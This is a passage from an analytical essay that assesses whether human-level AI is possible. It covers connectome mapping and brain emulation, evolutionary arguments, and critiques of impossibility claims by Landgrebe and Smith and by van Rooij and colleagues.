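Three commentators on Chalmers's paper thought there is more to intelligence than processing information. Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, Francis Heylighen that it would lack a body, and Chris Nunn that it would lack a culture. Chalmers answered that he had never equated intelligence with information processing, and that his argument works equally well for human-level understanding. He added that engineers could give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain's body and surroundings along with the brain, though he conceded that this might take more resources. A stronger answer to Nunn is that an emulation of an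 adult's brain would start with everything the adult had learned, including a language and a culture.

### How far emulation has come

A connectome is a complete map of the connections between an animal's neurons. To make one, researchers slice a preserved brain into extremely thin sections, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron through the images. People then correct the software's mistakes.

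In September 2026 an international consortium published the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest so far by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The project took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement by MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that helped lead it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many.

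| Nervous system | Neurons | State of the wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete since 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 | Complete since 2023 |
| Adult fruit fly, female brain | About 140,000 | Complete since 2024 |
| Adult fruit fly, male brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete since 2026 |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Images complete, corrections under way |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
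| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

Even the human sample is mostly unchecked. Researchers had fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field. But mapping has become much cheaper. The survey estimates that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that rate, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. This is at the low end of a Wellcome Trust estimate, reported by Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, that correcting a mouse connectome by hand would cost $7–21 billion.

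Mapping a human brain at the same price per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost per neuron kept falling at its average rate since 1986, the total would reach $10 billion in about fifty years. This estimate is rough because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva, but the latest AI tools make far fewer mistakes than earlier ones, so people have less to correct.

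### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a perfect connectome would not be an emulation, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). A connectome gives the number of connections between any two neurons, but not the exact strength of each connection, the time a signal takes to cross it, or the neurons' electrical properties. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the brain's chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody knows which of the missing details matter. Candidates include particular proteins, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

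One experiment suggests many of these details may not matter. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's brain from its connectome, as Mineault describes. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. The model still produced simple behaviours when they activated its sugar-sensitive neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that such models correctly predicted how the fly's circuits for feeding and grooming work. However, Mineault points out that wiring differs little from one fly to the next and largely determines what a fly's brain does, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. A model this crude may therefore work much worse for a mouse or a person.

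After the male fly's connectome came out, people posted videos of simulated flies playing video games, including the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run from the senses through the brain to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. The roundworm is a better test, because researchers have had a map of its wiring for forty years. Simulations of the worm with a body and an environment now reproduce basic behaviours, modest progress for an animal with 302 neurons.

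Wiring is easier to map than activity, because researchers can take years to photograph a preserved brain but have to record activity while the animal is alive. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons, and complete recordings of a mammal's brain will probably remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn from small animals how structure determines activity, and then apply this knowledge to the wiring diagrams of larger brains. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset of the kind this plan needs, which combines wiring and whole-brain activity from the same zebrafish larva.

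Computing power is a less serious obstacle. The survey's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that a human-scale simulation would need 1–3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second. But such estimates depend heavily on how much detail the simulation needs. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom collected figures for single neurons, ranging from about 1,000 operations per second for the simplest models to about ten billion for the most detailed. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ operations per second.

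Some projects that sound like emulation have a different goal. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Its team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). These scans do not show single neurons, so the model could learn to predict patterns of brain activity but could not copy the circuits that produce them. Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue in a review, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, that measurement limits digital twins more than computing power does. They want a copy of a particular living person's brain that changes as the person changes, which is more than Chalmers's argument requires. A copy of any one brain,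 including a dead donor's, would be enough for human-level AI.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now believe a human brain will eventually be emulated, probably in a few decades. Chalmers, replying to Plotnitsky's worry about complexity, allowed much more time. He guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure inside neurons and across the brain, and one more for the body and environment. He admitted that these estimates are not science. Still, progress since then fits them, especially as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The second premise would be harder to defend if a faithful copy turned out to need molecular detail throughout the brain.

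### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. Hans Moravec, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution's success suggests intelligence is not extremely hard to produce, so engineers will probably find a way. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could run an artificial version of evolution on computers until it produced human-level intelligence.

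Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. The existence of people does not prove this, because of an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it evolved.

How much it weakens the case depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. One of them knows the set-up and learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

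Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers in some group, such as intelligent beings. Before she learns her room number, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are, so learning that she is in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that she should treat her own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and learning her room number makes them equally likely.

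The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers like us, and this outweighs almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The assumption also has the odd consequence that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us has to be certain that they exist. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but an argument that depended on it would probably not convince many sceptics.

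### Evidence that survives the selection effect

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the existence of people is not evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because any intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved in their own ancestry. Other facts about evolution can be evidence, because this selection effect does not guarantee that anything similar evolved in other animals.

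The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses independently evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate evolutionary branches. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution therefore probably did not need extraordinary luck to get from the first nervous systems to animals like these.

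Luck could still have played a large part before or after that stretch. Nervous systems like those of our common ancestor with the octopus evolved only once, so their evolution may have been very unlikely. There is also no second example of evolution going from crow-level to human-level intelligence, but people drove the other hominids to extinction and may have prevented any rival from evolving, which weakens this evidence. Finally, octopus and crow brains may work in ways that could never scale up to human intelligence, just as the methods of a chess program do not carry over to other tasks.

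The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence did not require a long series of very lucky steps. Humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the period in which Earth can support life. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. In a model developed by Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson, intelligence then evolves as early as it did on Earth on about 0.8ⁿ of the planets where it evolves at all. That share is 21% for seven steps, but only one in five billion for a hundred. The model also suggests that at most one such step occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

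Carter himself drew a less encouraging conclusion from the timing. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, most civilisations would appear early in their planet's life, yet ours appeared late. He thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet lasts, and that we are a rare exception. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this counts against very easy evolution, but they think the evidence as a whole weakens the evolutionary argument for AI without refuting it. I accept their verdict on biology, but it leaves out that engineers can skip some of evolution's hardest problems, such as inventing the living cell.

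Even if evolution did not need much luck, that does not mean engineers will succeed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument from problem difficulty also needs an independent reason for optimism about engineers. But someone optimistic enough about engineers would expect them to solve even extremely hard problems, and so would not need the evolutionary argument.

### The cost of repeating evolution

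The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on computing power, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much it would need. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, and they multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. They estimate that simulating these 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year of computer time would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the neurons are. The lower figure looks too low, since multiplying their inputs gives at least 10³⁴.

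The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶ operations per second. At the cited rate of improvement, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century of progress would raise that to about 10³¹, only the very bottom of the estimated range.

Engineers could avoid much of this work. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and it often works against intelligence because large brains use a lot of energy. Engineers could select for intelligence alone and test their candidates in simple artificial environments. Shulman and Bostrom think this would save many orders of magnitude, but they cannot say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. They doubt the savings would be large enough for this version of the argument to succeed.

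Chalmers replied that artificial evolution does not have to repeat natural history, only to resemble it enough to produce an intelligent system. But he accepted that complexity and selection effects raise real doubts about the evolutionary argument, and he treated it as secondary to the emulation argument. That seems right, because the selection effect does not weaken the emulation argument. A working brain is available to copy, however unlikely it was to evolve.

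### Learning without copying a brain

Chalmers describes machine learning as a separate path, in which engineers create an initial system and a learning algorithm, and the system develops its abilities through exposure to the right environment. In a modern neural network, the initial system contains a very large number of adjustable values. The network attempts a task, a program measures its errors, and the learning algorithm changes each value slightly to reduce them. After enough repetitions, the network can do things that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as recognising a face.

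Engineers on this path judge a system by its results, not its resemblance to a brain, so they do not need a brain scan. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the emulation survey, describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brain models despite the similar terminology. Engineers also do not need a theory of the mind. Igor Aleksander objected that people would need complete knowledge of themselves and a complete cognitive psychology to design a system more intelligent than they are. Chalmers answered that designers would not need that knowledge, because machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one.

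He also thought that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI before anyone understood it. That reply is less convincing, because researchers have to know which details of a brain matter before they can decide what to measure. Machine learning avoids this difficulty and does not depend on the premise that the brain is a machine. If human thought involved something nonphysical, a trained system might still match people's intellectual work by other means.

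A given learning method is not guaranteed to reach the human level. A sufficiently exact copy of a brain should behave like a brain, but a neural network might stop improving well short of one. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. This example shows why such a model is not an emulation of the writer, but it is weaker evidence against human-level AI. Human-level AI has to solve unfamiliar problems as well as people do, and it does not need any particular person's memories to do that.

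In 2010 Chalmers admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Aleksander argued that existing AI showed human-level AI to be far off. Chalmers answered that this might cast doubt on predictions of human-level AI within years or perhaps decades, but not within centuries. Both wrote before most of deep learning's successes, so their assessments of the technology are out of date, but Chalmers's answer about timescales still holds.

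### From capacity to arrival

If these arguments succeed, they show that people will have the capacity to create human-level AI, but a defeater could still keep them from using it. Suppose that by 2150 scientists could scan a brain and run it on a computer, and could train a neural network to the human level, but every government enforced a ban on both. Chalmers's premises would all be true, but there would be no human-level AI.

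The same would hold if humanity destroyed itself first, as Prinz suggested it might. More evidence about brains or algorithms would not change that. A complete human connectome would strengthen the case that people can build human-level AI, but it would not show that they will want to or that nobody will stop them.

Disaster, disinclination or prevention could keep human-level AI from ever arriving only by closing every workable path to it and keeping them all closed. If people lost interest in brain emulation, companies could still train neural networks, and a ban on large neural networks would leave emulation open.

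## The case that human-level AI is impossible

If people will never be able to build human-level AI, it will not arrive even if nobody tries to stop it. Philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have given very different reasons for thinking that people can never build it. Some argue that no machine could match a person. Others argue that people will never learn how to build such a machine, or that building one would take more time than anyone has.

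The strictest kind of impossibility is mathematical. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2022) argues that only a proof of this kind could show that some part of human thinking is uncomputable, and that no such proof has been generally accepted. He does not try to rule out physical limits, which could put human-level AI out of reach in practice even if all human thinking is computable.

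### Gödel, rules and understanding

The best-known mathematical argument starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent, mechanically specified system of arithmetic, there is a true statement that nobody can prove within the system. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people are therefore more sophisticated than any machine. A machine that proves theorems works within one such system, so there is a true statement it can't prove, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later made a similar argument that the brain does something no algorithm can do.

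However, Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true if the system is consistent. A system that captured all of a person's mathematical ability would be so complicated that nobody could tell whether it was consistent, and since people make mistakes, it might well be inconsistent. Lucas's standard also has little to do with human-level AI. Most people have never followed Gödel's proof, so a machine could match the average person's intellectual work without being able to do what Lucas describes.

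Chalmers replies to Lucas and Penrose that an AI does not have to be a classical computer. Penrose himself attributes the brain's nonalgorithmic abilities to quantum processes, which engineers might also use.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that the brain does not work by manipulating symbols according to rules. Much AI research at the time consisted of writing such rules. Chalmers replies similarly that the brain could still be another type of machine, such as a network of simple units, and that engineers could build machines of that type. They have since done so with neural networks, so Dreyfus's criticism, even if correct, applies to a method that most AI developers no longer rely on.

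The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person writes replies that look like a native speaker's, but understands none of them. Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a system that behaves exactly like a person might not be intelligent.

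Chalmers disagrees with both, but he can also avoid the dispute because he measures intelligence by behaviour. Systems that produced apparently superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. Searle even assumes in his example that a machine could converse as well as a person, so the example gives no reason to doubt that AI could do people's intellectual work.

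That leaves the view that the mind is partly nonphysical and influences the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most important remaining objection. He is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in ways engineers could not reproduce. He adds that people know too little about the brain and consciousness to consider the matter settled.

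### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the mind is physical but argue that human-level AI is impossible. They made their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) restates the case and replies to objections.

They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations, from "complex systems", whose behaviour cannot. A complex system evolves, and its parts depend on one another. Several physical forces act on it at once, and it exchanges energy with its surroundings instead of settling into equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on context, and even the range of states it can be in changes over time. Turbulent water is a fairly simple example, and a person in a natural and social environment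 is a much harder one.

Landgrebe and Smith then argue as follows. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Mathematicians can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, so no program can reproduce it. Faster computers would not help, because people would still have no adequate model to run on them.

Machine learning seems to offer a way around this, since engineers do not have to write the model themselves. But Landgrebe and Smith use the concept of ergodicity to argue that the training examples can never be good enough.

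A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In an idealised bottle of water at rest, each molecule spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so tracking one molecule for long enough shows how all of them are distributed. If a process is not ergodic, the history of one case can be a poor guide to the average over all cases, and vice versa.

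To illustrate this, they borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, depending on a fair coin flip. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a player who wins half the time is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%.

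Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, but only about 14% of players are ahead, and a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. After 1,000 rounds only about one player in 7,000 is ahead. A few extremely lucky players account for the rising average, and nearly everyone else loses almost all their money.

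### Why training data might never be enough

A model's low average error on its training examples is evidence of low error on future cases only if those cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith claim that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so people will always meet situations that the training data do not represent. Even a model that did very well on past data would then have no guarantee of doing well on new data. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces.

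The gamble does not support such a strong conclusion. It is non-ergodic, but two numbers and a coin describe it completely. A learning algorithm that saw a few dozen rounds could work out both numbers and calculate the odds of any future result, because the rule by which wealth changes stays the same. Non-ergodicity by itself is therefore not an obstacle to learning. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, so their case depends on the other features of those systems.

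Suppose a factory makes coins with many different biases, and someone picks one and tosses it forever. The coin's long-run share of heads will usually differ from the average over all coins, so the process is non-ergodic. But a machine that had learned from thousands of these coins could estimate the bias of a new one after a few dozen tosses. People do something similar when they get to know a stranger.

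The lack of a guarantee that a model will work when conditions change also does not show that human-level AI is impossible. The model may fail badly, or it may do fairly well because the new conditions resemble the old ones in ways that matter. A doctor who moves to another country meets unfamiliar diseases and customs, but most of what she knows still applies. Mathematics alone cannot determine how well a machine will cope with such changes, because that depends on what the machine has learned.

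In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith tied their argument to the more specific claim that no machine could ever hold open-ended conversations, an ability they considered necessary for general intelligence. They argued that no known type of mathematical model fits human dialogue, that conversations vary too much for anyone to collect enough training data, and that much of what speakers mean is implicit, so their words alone do not reveal it. They wrote that assistants of the time, such as Siri and Alexa, came nowhere near human conversation.

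The claim about data looks weaker now, because the text that companies collected was enough to train chatbots that can discuss almost any topic. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, already thought that ChatGPT arguably gave appropriate responses to whole conversations, although he denied that it understood them. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chatbots still have not mastered every kind of dialogue. But people also misunderstand each other, and chatbots' failures are much weaker evidence for impossibility than a complete absence of conversing machines would have been.

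In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe language models as partial models of a complex system and say that these models capture, for example, mostly correct syntax. This understates what the models can do, because answering a question about an unfamiliar legal contract takes much more than producing grammatical sentences. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with new data will show that machines cannot cope with word sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since most long sentences that people type into a chatbot have never appeared anywhere before.

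### Whether physics makes the brain computable

Critics of Landgrebe and Smith have two theoretical replies. The first relies on theorems about neural networks proved around 1990. A network with just one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, if it has enough units. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it.

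Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorems but deny that they help. The theorems establish that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. They also apply to a fixed function on a fixed range of inputs, whereas new kinds of input keep appearing in the world. These are fair points, so believers in human-level AI also need evidence that training can make a network intelligent.

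The second reply comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Philosophers call this the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, because it extends an older thesis of Alonzo Church and Turing about what people can calculate by following mechanical steps. Deutsch argued that an ordinary computer could not perfectly simulate quantum systems, and he described a quantum computer that could. If he is right and the brain is a finite physical system, a quantum computer could simulate it, so human-level AI is possible in principle.

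Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. Their stronger objection is that a simulation needs the system's equations and starting conditions, and nobody can obtain either for a brain. By their count, a simulation would have to specify the initial quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They argue that nobody will ever know all this, not that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone did.

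This is a good answer to anyone who infers from physics alone that people will build human-level AI, because a program can exist mathematically even if no one can find it. It is much less effective against whole brain emulation, which does not aim to copy every particle. A brain's molecules move constantly and it never returns to exactly the same quantum state, yet a person who could do long division yesterday can usually do it today. Intelligence must therefore survive enormous changes in microscopic detail, and a copy that got most of those details wrong might still work.

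Landgrebe and Smith argue against coarser copies of the brain. They say intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to function, since psychiatric diseases and intoxicating drugs impair it. These impairments show that some of the brain's chemistry matters, which people who work on emulation already accept, but not that all of it does.

They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would not predict an open environment. It would follow one possible course of events and face the same uncertain future as everyone else. That is also true of the person whose brain it copies, and human-level AI only has to deal with the future about as well as people do. People regularly fail to predict wars, market crashes and what their children will say next.

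### Practical impossibility and imperfect models

Landgrebe and Smith say that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, and in their book they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport thinks they have shown much less. He says that "we cannot model complex systems" could mean either that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for doing so or that there can never be such a method. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim but offer evidence only for the first.

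Rapaport finds many examples in Landgrebe and Smith's book. They write that no "known" or "existing" type of mathematics fits complex systems, which leaves room for new types. They give the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility but do not offer a comparable proof of their own. They argue that inventing better mathematics would take a greater advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled this out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. Hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, but their descendants invented it. He also points out that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems describes them as algorithmic.

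In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith do not answer Rapaport, but they move closer to his view by accepting that a simulation of the brain may be possible in principle. They defend the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models it would need, and still claim that no machine will ever be generally intelligent.

A permanent practical obstacle would be enough to support that claim, because nobody could ever build a human-level machine, even if its design contained no contradiction. But Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that the obstacle is permanent, because Chalmers's first premise allows centuries for human-level AI. The limits of today's mathematics, though good evidence about the next few years, are poor evidence about the year 2300.

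Rapaport's other main criticism is that a perfect model may be unnecessary. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that people drive without it, and that a self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith also say that a machine with an inadequate model of language might answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question or fail to understand a pun, but people sometimes do both. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

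He even suggests that a perfect model might be a hindrance. A balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas in the balloon, but a list of the positions of all its atoms would only distract him. Animals' senses filter out nearly everything around them for the same reason. If people think with simplified models of the world, simplified models are enough for human-level intelligence, at least in human brains.

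Landgrebe and Smith also assume that emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only way to get human-level AI. Rapaport disagrees, since most AI researchers want to reproduce what intelligence does, not the way the brain does it. He distinguishes simulation, which only has to give the same results, from emulation, which also has to reproduce the steps that lead to them. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different methods. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to the claim that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

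Rapaport's criticisms refute the claim of mathematical impossibility, but they do not show that anyone will find a good enough model. He expects that statistical learning with neural networks will not be enough alone, and that engineers may have to combine it with explicit reasoning and common sense, or raise a machine among people like a child. How imperfect a model can be and still match an average person is an empirical question.

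### Would the argument rule out human learning?

People also learn from limited past experience and then face new situations. Most people born in 1950 learned to use smartphones and the internet, though they grew up with neither. If past data could never prepare a learner for a non-ergodic world, people should be unable to cope with it either.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that brains are different because they can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. But people have a great deal of preparation. They inherit brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, then spend about two decades growing up in a society that teaches them a language and many skills. Without this preparation, they would not respond adequately to a job interview, for example.

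Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they cannot say that people cope with new situations by nonphysical means. Some physical system therefore learns from a limited past and still handles an open future well enough. If brains can do this, non-ergodicity does not make it impossible. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that engineers will never understand the brain well enough to build something similar, but that reply depends entirely on their earlier claim that nobody can obtain a model of a complex system, and the argument about training data adds nothing to it.

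Engineers may not need such a model, since brains evolved without one and machine learning does not require one in advance. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, tied to the data that produced it. That is true, but it does not distinguish the network from a brain, whose abilities also depend on a person's experience and evolutionary history.

This comparison does not rule out a more modest version of the argument. People may learn from very few examples in ways that no machine does, and neural networks need far more text than any child hears. That would be a good reason to expect current methods, but not every possible method, to fall short in some areas.

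### The complexity of learning to act like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, try to supply the kind of proof that Landgrebe and Smith lack. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so they accept that human-level AI is possible in principle. But they claim to prove that creating it is intractable, which means the time and data required would grow so fast with the complexity of the task that nobody could finish.

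Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work of solving it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of bits needed to describe the situation, and intractable otherwise. If the work grows as n², going from 10 bits to 100 multiplies it by 100. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, the same change takes it from about a thousand steps to about 10³⁰.

Van Rooij and colleagues define a problem called AI-by-Learning, in which an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to build a human-like AI. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. The examples contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way.

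The standard for success is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of behaviours that people might display in situation s. A program A that picked behaviours at random would be human-like with probability |Bₛ| ÷ |B|. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

where ε(n) is a small margin that shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 50 of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With situations of 1,000 bits and a margin of 1/n², she has to beat 5% by one part in a million. She does not even have to succeed every time she tries, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

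The proof is by contradiction and uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program can predict every label correctly, or no short program can predict them noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. Although the two cases are very different, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as planning the shortest route through many cities. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist.

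Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could feed it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", let it produce a program, and test the program on new examples. If the program did noticeably better than chance, the first case would be true. If repeated attempts never produced such a program, the second would almost certainly be true. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

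They conclude from this theorem that any AI companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations and seems human-like only because nobody has tested it rigorously. They also argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must have a tractable procedure that provably finds it, and that their theorem shows no such procedure exists.

This last demand is too strict. Inventors rarely have a procedure that provably leads to an invention, but it can still be reasonable to forecast that they will succeed. The theorem also concerns an engineer who has only examples of behaviour to work with. A brain scan contains a different kind of information, so the theorem would not rule out whole brain emulation even if it ruled out machine learning. But if the theorem did apply to machine learning from human behaviour, it would be a very serious objection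 to the method most of the industry relies on.

### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the theorem does not apply to learning from human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that can learn from human behaviour, but the proof requires one that can learn from any distribution of examples that a computer could generate efficiently, because the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any such distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for both distributions, but a method could work well on human behaviour and fail on arbitrary strings.

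Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. Because the proof uses no facts about people, it would equally show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial.

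According to Guerzhoy, the proof does establish that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, and cryptographers depend on patterns that are easy to produce and practically impossible to learn. Human behaviour, by contrast, has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar.

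His objection seems decisive against the theorem as van Rooij and colleagues state it. Their proof sketch begins with an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and passes its data directly to the learning method. They make Dr. Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring her method to work on data that no human would ever produce. The result is therefore not a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

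Guerzhoy considers several ways to repair the proof. One is to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, but nobody has such a definition. Another is to find some part of human behaviour that cannot be learned. For instance, people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key, but no other person could either, so this would not make the machine less capable than people. Many such algorithms would become easier to learn if the training data included the intermediate steps that people write down.

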